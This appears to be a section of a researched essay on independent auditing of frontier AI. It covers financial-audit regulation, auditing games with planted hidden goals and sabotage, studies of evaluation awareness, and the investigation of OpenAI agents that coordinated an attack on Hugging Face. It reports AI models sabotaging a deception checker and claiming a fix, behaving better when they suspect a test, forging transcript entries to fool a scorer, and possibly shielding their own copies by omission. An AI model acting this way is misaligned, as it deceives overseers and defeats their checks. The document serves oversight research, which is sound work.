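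The PCAOB inspects firms that audit public companies, the largest every year and the others at least once every three years. Its most serious published finding, a "Part I.A" deficiency, means that the auditor approved the accounts without enough evidence. If an auditor accepts a company's report of $50 million of inventory in a warehouse without counting any of it, the audit is deficient even if all the inventory is there. A deficiency rate therefore measures how often auditors approved accounts without enough evidence, and is a poor measure of how many accounts were wrong.

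In 2025 inspectors examined parts of 780 audits and found deficiencies in 23% of them, down from 38% the year before, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). The rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit about 80% of the US stock market by value, fell from 20% to 8%. The rate was 32% for American firms that audit 100 or fewer public companies and are outside the global networks, and 58% for foreign firms outside those networks.

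George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved this much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), Kramer calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but admits this is speculation about a confidential process. The PCAOB's chairman and the SEC's chief accountant used to work at EY, and Kramer wants confirmation that they stayed out of any decision about EY's results.

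Audit firms have argued privately that the earlier, higher rates partly reflected minor errors that inspectors would once have ignored, according to a report on the accountants' site CAalley. Audit regulators worldwide reported slightly more findings in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, so the American improvement wasn't part of a global one. The published rates don't show whether auditors improved, inspectors became more lenient, or both.

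The PCAOB still has its legal powers, but it is weaker than it was two years ago. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the clause. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. In 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 enforcement actions over audits before its chair left in July and only five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. In August 2026 it planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It still sets standards, with the SEC's approval. The latest, on how audit firms control the quality of their work, takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone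 for the PCAOB'*).

### Few clients and few auditors

An AI auditor with four equal clients loses 25% of its income when one leaves, compared with 1% for an auditor with 100. It may be unable to replace that client, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. It also has to worry that publishing harsh reports will put off the other three.

Even a client that provides little of an audit firm's revenue can have too much influence. Enron provided well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who ran the account depended on it far more than the firm did. Credit ratings offer further evidence of client influence. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

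AI auditors also depend on developers for access, even if a charity pays their salaries. Free use of models creates a smaller dependence. For example, OpenAI supplied credits for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Embedded evaluators have the most access, so they would lose the most if a developer withdrew it.

A shortage of auditors makes them less dependent on any one developer. A developer that can choose from only three qualified firms can't easily dismiss one, and each firm has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in concentrated markets, but point out that in the United States it has not been enough to keep audits reliable without regulation.

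### Other ways to pay for AI audits

The auditee-pays model is practical because nobody has to set up a fund and a developer can hire an auditor who suits its systems. Brundage and colleagues would reduce the conflict of interest by requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, standardizing the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for favourable auditors, and imposing a waiting period on people who move between auditors and AI companies. They don't think these measures are enough, and call for urgent work on other payment models.

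A regulator could assign the auditor and set the fee, even if the developer still paid it. The developer could not then reward leniency by hiring the same firm again. California's AB 1 would take a step in this direction by having the state assign evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all measuring the same pollutants, but today's AI evaluators have different specialties. A random draw among them might send biosecurity specialists to inspect a computer network, so the regulator would need to draw from a list of firms qualified for each part of the audit.

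Yearly draws would also waste a lot of effort, because an auditor may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. A three-year term with no renewal would give the auditor time to learn the systems and remove the incentive to please the developer to get another contract, though the auditor might still hope for a job there.

An industry levy would break the direct financial link between AI developers and their auditors. Sarbanes-Oxley already funds the PCAOB this way, mainly through a fee on listed companies. Suppose six AI developers spend a total of $60 billion a year, and each needs a $5 million audit and $1 million of repeat checks. A levy of 0.06% of their spending would cover the total cost of $36 million. But a levy is not much use if developers still choose their auditors, because auditors will have a reason to please them.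 Whoever distributes the money also gains influence over the auditors, so developers should not control the fund.

Investors have a reason to want the truth about a company they own, but each would rather read an audit report that another investor paid for. They might also prefer to keep bad news private until they have sold their shares, and they don't bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Insurers have more reason to be strict because they pay the claims, unless their policies exclude AI losses. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require frontier companies that sell to the government to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

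For compulsory audits, assigning auditors and paying them from a levy looks better than the alternatives, because the developer can't choose its auditor or control the fee. This is also the closest option to what the Gujarat researchers did, although they checked the auditors' work as well.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a body to do that checking, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They want it to be private so that it can adapt as quickly as the industry does. The FRONTIER Act would instead give some of these powers to a government official, and Illinois does not assign them to anyone.

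Such a body could inspect a random fifth of AI audits each year. If an auditor had declared a developer's access controls effective after reading only the security policy, the inspector would record a deficiency, even if the controls worked. Inspectors could also check redacted evidence. Readers of METR's November report on Anthropic couldn't see most of the evidence behind its main conclusions. An inspector with the full report could tell the public whether the evidence supported those conclusions, without revealing the evidence itself. But another group of people would then hold the developer's secrets.

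Government approval gives a body legitimacy, but it also lets an unsympathetic administration weaken that body without repealing any law, as the PCAOB's recent history shows. The SEC has been able to dismiss PCAOB board members at will since a Supreme Court decision in 2010. Fixed terms and secure funding from a levy would give an AI inspector some protection, though courts might not allow strong limits on dismissal.

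Copying the Gujarat checks for AI audits would be harder still. Sampling and analysing a plant's pollution cost around 20,000 rupees ($400), and a second team with the same instruments could get a comparable number ten days later. Specialists could need weeks to repeat an investigation into whether a model might sabotage its developer, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. If the second team finds nothing, that may be because it searched less skilfully than the first.

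Financial inspectors can also rely on auditing standards and on agreed rules for recording a sale or valuing a loan. Frontier AI still lacks comparable standards and rules, so an inspector of AI audits could more easily catch auditors who skipped work than those who worked hard but reached a bad conclusion.

Some parts of an AI audit are still easy to check again. A second auditor can count the names on an access log, or confirm that a developer ran a promised test before releasing a model. For the rest, an inspector could use an idea that Duflo and colleagues take from economic theory: secretly change something and see whether the monitor reports it. The inspector could, for example, have an AI auditor examine a model in which someone has planted a flaw.

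## Experiments on whether auditors can find a hidden flaw

In 2025, Anthropic began planting flaws in its own models to test auditors. In what it calls an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to misbehave, and another group tries to find the flaw without knowing what it is. Because the first group knows the answer, it can score the second group's work, which nobody can do after an ordinary audit.

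### Four teams and a concealed goal

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues taught a version of Anthropic's model Claude a secret goal: to write whatever reward models would score well, even if the answer was worse for the user. Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human judges, and they can mistakenly give worse answers higher scores.

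The training had three stages, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the work on a different model. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on most of these biases, and finally to hide its goal when questioned. In the replication, the model also acted on biases that it had read about but not been trained to act on, which suggests that it had learned a general goal as well as a set of habits.

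Four teams of researchers then investigated the original model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth had only black-box access and failed despite extensive efforts, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The article gives no exact time limit, but Marks spoke of teams spending "a few days" on such audits.

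One successful technique was to have the model write the user's next message, which sometimes revealed its hidden goal. The model had learned to hide the goal when it answered as an assistant, but not when it wrote the user's side of a conversation. This worked in only 1.2% of attempts, so the researchers needed many of them. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's activations into features that people can often interpret, and found features that became active when the model was reasoning about its hidden goal.

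The result supports giving auditors deep access, but only one team went without it, and that team might have failed for other reasons. The game was also easier than a real audit. The teams knew the model had a flaw, so a team that had found nothing after a day had good reason to keep looking, whereas a real auditor might then decide the model was sound. The flaw may also have left clearer traces inside the model than one that develops by accident, because researchers had planted it through narrow, deliberate training.

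Even planted flaws can be hard to find. When Sheshadri and colleagues had their replica of Anthropic's model write the user's messages, the messages almost never revealed the planted goal. An auditor who had learned this technique on Anthropic's model would have found out almost nothing by using it on the replica.

Marks told VentureBeat that a developer might one day give a new model to the people best at finding hidden goals, and that their failure to find one would provide "some assurance". In this game, the fourth team's failure would have provided false assurance, because the model did have a hidden goal.

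### Telling saboteurs from sound models

Marks and colleagues gave the teams only a flawed model, so the game couldn't show whether the teams would have wrongly flagged a sound one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, describe a later Anthropic game that could. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. When a user asked one saboteur to repair a crashed program that checked AI outputs for signs of deception, the model emptied the program's list of warning signs and reported that the program was fixed.

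An automated agent called Petri first held about 2,100 test conversations with the five models. Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results and classified every model correctly. He estimated a chance above 97% that each of the three saboteurs was trying to sabotage Anthropic, and below 50% for each of the other two models.

Petri's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had usually marked the incriminating conversations correctly, but they didn't stand out in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found the other two by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

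Three saboteurs are too few to measure an auditor's skill. An auditor who catches half of such models would still catch all three one time in eight. The models also had no training in hiding their sabotage, and some wrote in their reasoning that they intended it. An outsider who knew Anthropic's models less well than Bowman might have needed longer.

### AI agents as auditors

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three AI agents that audit models. Such agents can play the same auditing game hundreds of times, whereas a person can play it only once because afterwards they know the answer. Developers could also use agents to audit more models than human staff have time for.

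The first agent played the game that Marks and colleagues had given to the four human teams. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early idea. When the researchers ran many copies and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The agent depended on interpretability tools and on a tool for searching the training data. The search tool may have helped a lot because the training data included the invented documents about biases, whereas a real flaw is unlikely to come with a written description. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the success rates may overstate its ability.

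The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour a researcher had named, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third looked for any worrying behaviour and found seven of the ten behaviours Anthropic had planted, but it produced many suspicious conversations for people to read.

Researchers needed many more flawed models to compare auditing tools properly. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. This standard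 is lenient, because readers would not trust a real audit report with nine false findings and one true one.

| Tools the agent had | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and a set of Petri's test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and one unusual way of prompting, such as writing the first words of the model's answer | 34.5–35.0% |
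| The same ways of prompting, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind a future flawed model would resemble, so an auditor who tests a tool only on the easy kind could trust it too much.

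Several tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them on their own but didn't help the agent, which the researchers call the "tool-to-agent gap". Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. For example, one tool lets the agent make a model continue raw text outside any conversation, but the agent never tried it in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The second AI model helped so much because it wrote and ran the prompts that the agent would have neglected.

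Other tools distracted the agent. One planted behaviour was to withhold information when users might harm animals. With ordinary chat, the agent identified it in 60 of 64 runs, but with Petri's conversations it did so in only 37, because it relied on them instead of exploring for itself. The honesty tool often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

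The agent could also have the right evidence and fail to understand it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent could have checked for faked solutions, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code instead.

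The results of AuditBench and the game with the four human teams are compatible, even though AuditBench's best tools didn't use the model's internals. Those tools still gave the agent more control over the model than an ordinary chat window does. Haiku 4.5 may also have been worse than Anthropic's interpretability researchers at making sense of a model's internals. It is much weaker than the best current models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to narrow the gap between having a tool and using it well. But the models under audit will also become more capable, and perhaps better at hiding flaws.

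Some flaws might lead a model to do badly on purpose on tests of its abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concludes that current methods may not detect this reliably.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes when someone is testing it, an ability called evaluation awareness, may also behave better during an audit than it does for customers. In *User awareness in frontier models*, the Transluce study that varied the user's apparent identity, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues examined a closely related ability that they call user awareness.

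The researchers used 280 real and made-up identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, made-up people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They put each person's name, email address and occupation where Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, normally gives a model such details. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to a request that might be harmful. The user's identity was not directly relevant to any of these tasks.

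Claude answered well-known AI people slightly differently from ordinary users. It was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problem, and it graded 0.11 points more harshly on a ten-point scale. The effects were larger for some individuals. Claude was 5 points less confident in its own predictions with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of its character, and 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat such a request as suspicious with Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry.

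The effect extends beyond Claude. Of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident about their own behaviour when the user appeared to be Askell, and the drop was statistically significant in 16 of them. A famous auditor who logs in under their own name might therefore see slightly different behaviour from what customers see. Auditors can reduce this problem by using several ordinary identities, but they would then miss any behaviour that appears only with particular people.

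Auditors now get much less warning of this from the reasoning of the latest Claude and GPT models, which mentions the user's identity in less than 3% of cases. The figure was 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for GLM-4.6, an older Chinese model, and it is still 63% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Zhong and colleagues don't explain the decline. They found that Claude still lost confidence when it answered without reasoning first, so a user's identity can affect a model's answer even if the model never mentions it. For Claude Sonnet, they saw only summaries of the reasoning, which might omit a passing remark about the user. Newer models may have learned in training to leave such remarks out, but nobody has shown this.

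Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour "when it doesn't think that you're looking". They could do this by reading records of real use, with suitable protection for customers' privacy. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that this doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. For example, a developer can't wait for real users to show whether a model would help with a biological attack.

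Models are also good at recognizing tests from their content. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. If someone picked one record of each kind at random, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test record as more test-like about 89% of the time. The weakest models would do so 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models did better than their predecessors. But the researchers asked the question directly, so their results don't show how often models consider the question unprompted.

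It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what a model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports an experiment that added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat. The line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With it, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative because it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task.

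Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which studied how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its results. Telling it what the evaluation was for improved them substantially if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. All six models also did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real work, so an auditor who relied on those tests would have underestimated how safely the models behaved.

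A test can also make a model look safer than it is, if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took unsafe actions in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Its suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the episodes that looked most like tests may also have contained the most obvious dangers.

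To measure evaluation awareness in its own audits, Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools review each test conversation, and another model judges whether awareness of the test influenced a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's conversations met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't correct the test results for this effect.

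An auditor in this position can refuse to reach a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that did so because a frontier model's output too often included statements that it was in a test. The public learned little about the model from the refusal, but a favourable verdict would have been misleading.

Auditors can also make their tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an auditing agent real system prompts, tools and code, and its score on a measure of realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which the models cheated didn't change significantly, so the less realistic tests may have been roughly accurate for that behaviour. An outside auditor would need the developer's help to do the same, because these materials are usually private.

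### What a passed audit means

Suppose 20% of models have a serious flaw, and audits catch 75% of the flawed models but also wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are flawed, and the audits catch 150 of them and pass the other 50. Of the 800 sound models, the audits flag 80 and pass 720. So 770 models pass, and 50 of them, or about 6.5%, have a serious flaw.

The audit is useful because passing it cuts the risk that a model is flawed from 20% to 6.5%. But if a developer releases ten models that have passed, and their flaws are unrelated, there is a 49% chance that at least one is flawed. A failed audit isn't conclusive either, since 80 of the 230 flagged models, about 35%, are sound. A regulator should therefore usually ask for a closer investigation before banning a model.

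The value of a pass depends heavily on what share of flaws the audits catch. If they caught only 22%, roughly the agent's success rate on AuditBench's hardest models, 156 flawed models would pass, and a model that passed would have an 18% chance of a flaw, hardly better than before the audit. The value of a pass also depends on how common flaws are. If half of all models were flawed, a model that passed the original audit would have a 22% chance of a flaw.

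Nobody knows how common hidden flaws are in frontier models, how often auditors would catch them, or how often auditors would raise false alarms. Auditing games can measure how often auditors catch planted flaws and, if the games include enough models without flaws, how often auditors raise false alarms. They can't measure how common real flaws are, because the researchers decide how many models to plant flaws in.

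A second audit helps if the second auditor catches different flaws. If the second auditor also catches 75% of the flawed models that passed the first audit and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, an expected 12.5 flawed models and 648 sound ones pass both audits. The chance that a model that passed both is flawed falls to 1.9%. But if both auditors use the same tools and miss the same 50 flaws, the second audit removes only sound models, and that chance rises slightly, to 7.2%.

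Auditors are more likely to share mistakes like this when models recognize tests, because a model that behaves well for one auditor may behave well for all of them. The 50 flawed models that pass would also not be a random sample of the 200. If 150 of the 200 misbehave openly and 50 misbehave only when they think nobody is testing them, the audits could catch all of the first group and none of the second.

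## The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had far more evidence than they could read, whereas auditors searching for a hidden flaw often have too little.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 of those then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI promised a review with outside advisers, according to Fortune (2026).

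### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt learned from six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR for the investigation.

On 29 July the team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for such cases, including how the agents reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the exercises had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI set the period to be examined as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records the team saw dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the causes of the behaviour, OpenAI's safeguards and its response. It also left out the secret message boards that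 agents had been using in training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the team paraphrased other passages. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text.

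OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited the team back twice, after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Nothing with confidence; the full message board arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | A much clearer account, but from transcripts covering only about 30% of the activity related to the attack |
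| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Most of the main findings, from transcripts covering a little over 90% of the activity on the message board |

A transcript records everything one agent did and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. Greenblatt later wrote on X that the team learned only on its third visit that the agents had falsified records and that one agent had organised much of the work. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public report would have missed both findings.

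### Nine seconds per message

The agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. If the three investigators each worked ten hours a day for six days, they had about nine seconds for each one. Many messages were strings of abbreviations that were hard to understand unless the reader knew what the sender had been doing.

Reading the transcripts would have taken far longer. Wijk and colleagues say that many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. If the average was 3 million tokens, or roughly 2.25 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours per transcript. At that rate, the whole team could not have finished two in the time it had, and one person would need nearly 100 working years to read all 1,300.

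The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Filters meant to stop the model from helping hackers interfered with the analysis until OpenAI provided access without them. OpenAI also raised the amount of text the team could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At the higher rate, the model could read all the transcripts in about ten minutes, on the same assumption about their length.

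The credits cost about $300 per transcript. The total was within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit, the lowest of their four levels. METR could have paid for the credits itself, though many smaller auditors could not. But only OpenAI could grant the higher limit and access to the unfiltered model.

### How the AI agents did the reading

The model searched every transcript 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or tampering with records. It listed the most relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the others, looked up some of the surrounding text, and wrote a summary. The investigators read selected passages themselves and tried to check the most important claims. Greenblatt says the investigators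 had the AI agents set out their arguments and evidence clearly enough for a person to judge.

The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of summaries and analysis, and the team had no time to go through much of the output from three of the searches.

The investigators had a better check on whether they had the right transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent look for the author of each. It found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and a likely author for another six. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the messages. The sample alone doesn't quite support that claim, since one failure in 100 is compatible with a true figure of about 95%. But the method is good because it starts from the messages, so it could have exposed missing transcripts that nobody had thought to request.

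The same method had already exposed a gap on the second visit, when the AI agent could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. It also showed that the agent was unreliable, because OpenAI searched more carefully and found who wrote six of them.

The investigators caught other mistakes. One AI agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception missed the falsified records. The investigators made mistakes too. For two visits, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of a project, when it was part of an agent's name.

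The AI agents also tended to take the side of the agents they were reading about. One attacking agent had labelled the malicious code it submitted to Hugging Face as routine diagnostics. The AI agent that summarised this episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had obtained approval from the other agents on the message board.

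The Next Web quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as saying that such flawed tools were supplementing "completely inadequate human time". Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". But Wijk and colleagues are right that they couldn't have done anything similar by hand in six days. Realistically, they could have read only a tiny sample of the transcripts, which would probably have shown that the agents were cheating but not how hundreds of them had organised themselves.

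### Could the model have misled them?

About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which meant the team had asked a model to report on misconduct by copies of itself. Those copies had readily helped other agents do things they knew were forbidden. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies, but could not rule out that the model "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture". They also worried that reading about agents helping each other might encourage the model to do the same.

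In *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) calls it a paradox that investigating powerful AI may require relying on AI. The novelist Robin Sloan points out that a deceptive model could report that it had read every message and found nothing. Sloan adds that even if the model is honest, people who delegate the reading miss questions they would have thought of while reading the documents themselves, because the model mostly answers the questions they gave it.

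Spot checks are much better at catching passages the model wrongly flags as deceptive than passages it misses. An investigator can check a flagged passage in a few minutes, but would have to read a whole transcript to be sure the model was right to find nothing in it. Leaving things out would therefore be the most effective way for a model to protect other agents.

Auditors could measure these omissions by adapting the experiments with planted flaws. They could insert invented misconduct into some transcripts and count how many episodes the model reported. They could also have another developer's model repeat the work. That would reduce the risk of a model protecting its own copies, though both models might still miss the same misconduct. OpenAI would also have to let a competitor's model read its agents' private reasoning, unless the auditor could run that model on OpenAI's computers.

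### Falsified records

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries that the agents had created. These entries showed a different command from the one the computer had run, or output that the command had not produced. In one test, a command that should have printed the word "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

The agents wrote false entries in their transcripts to fool an automated scorer, which they believed would check whether they had solved the exercises in the approved way. OpenAI's version of the exercises included no such check, but the investigators later read the same transcripts.

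All the false entries the team found were small tests and easy to recognise. A more skilful falsification would be designed to be harder to find. Wijk and colleagues think a serious falsification is unlikely, because they would expect to have seen some cases of intermediate skill as well. That is reasonable, but it assumes the AI agents would have spotted those cases, and the search that found the 96 missed some others.

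Because the investigation covered a limited period, even the evidence from within that period was harder to judge. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it, so they could probably have edited or deleted old messages. The team thought this unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it and had failed when they tried earlier, but it couldn't check because it had no transcripts from those later days.

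An auditor normally assumes that a company's logs are accurate unless a person has altered them. Here the subjects of the investigation could write to the logs, so an auditor also needs records they could not change. A financial auditor who doubts a company's bank statements can ask the bank. Hugging Face had its own records and counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in them over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The team relied on Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines for some technical details. A fuller audit could match the two companies' records action by action. Any action that appeared only in Hugging Face's records would point to a gap or a false entry in OpenAI's.

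### Firm findings and doubtful ones

Wijk and colleagues were most confident about what they could see directly. The messages existed, and the team could trace nearly all of a random sample to their authors. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some wrote that it was unethical, but very few held back. The team also thought it clear that nearly all the attackers ran on two models, about 95% of them on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

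The investigators were less sure why the agents attacked. They concluded that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, whereas early reports, including The Decoder's, said the agents wanted to steal the answers. The AI agents used in the investigation analysed 100 attackers, found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases, and judged it the main motive in about 60%. The investigators had no time to check those judgements carefully, and acknowledge that the two motives were often hard to separate. But the attackers had also worked out how to generate the correct answers days before the attack, which supports the investigators' conclusion because it left little need to steal them.

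Some figures depended on how strict the AI agents' search criteria were. The strict search found that at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria found around 50%. The model was also poor at distinguishing attempts to alter records from attempts to trick the scorer, so the team combined the two categories in its charts.

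The team had least confidence in its negative findings. It found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did so, and only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people. It warned that it might have missed clearer cases of such evasion. The evasion finding matters most for judging whether the agents were plotting against OpenAI's staff, and it rests almost entirely on the model's report that there was little evidence.

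Even with these doubts, the outsiders added a lot. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), was disappointed by OpenAI's own account, which mostly confirmed what was already known. He found the independent account far more alarming.

### Did OpenAI's terms prevent a real investigation?

Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a 9 September letter to OpenAI arguing that the company may have limited the inquiry. Citing the *New York Times*, Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms, supplied data on only one week and restricted other access. He added that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts, which he took as a sign that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

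Wijk and colleagues describe most of these limits, but they judge OpenAI's conduct more favourably. They say that its staff answered questions openly, and that the company collected new data at their request and set an excellent precedent by bringing in outsiders while its own investigation was still going on. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The team could confirm the second reason from the transcripts, but the first was outside its scope.

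This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI gave the team too little evidence about the attack, since the company eventually handed over nearly all of it, but it doesn't answer the complaint about scope. The attack on Hugging Face was one episode in a longer series, and OpenAI excluded other episodes from the investigation, including a break-in to its own systems. That break-in may matter more for safety, because OpenAI builds and controls its models on those systems.

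The investigators also disclosed that OpenAI commented on the structure, emphasis and tone of their drafts, and that they made some changes in response. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and say this affected some decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

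### What a full inquiry would need

METR published a proposal for such investigations the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log every serious incident and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely. A full investigation would establish what the agents did and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. It would then trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would address those causes.

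| What METR proposed | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | Transcripts covering most of one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None |
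| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

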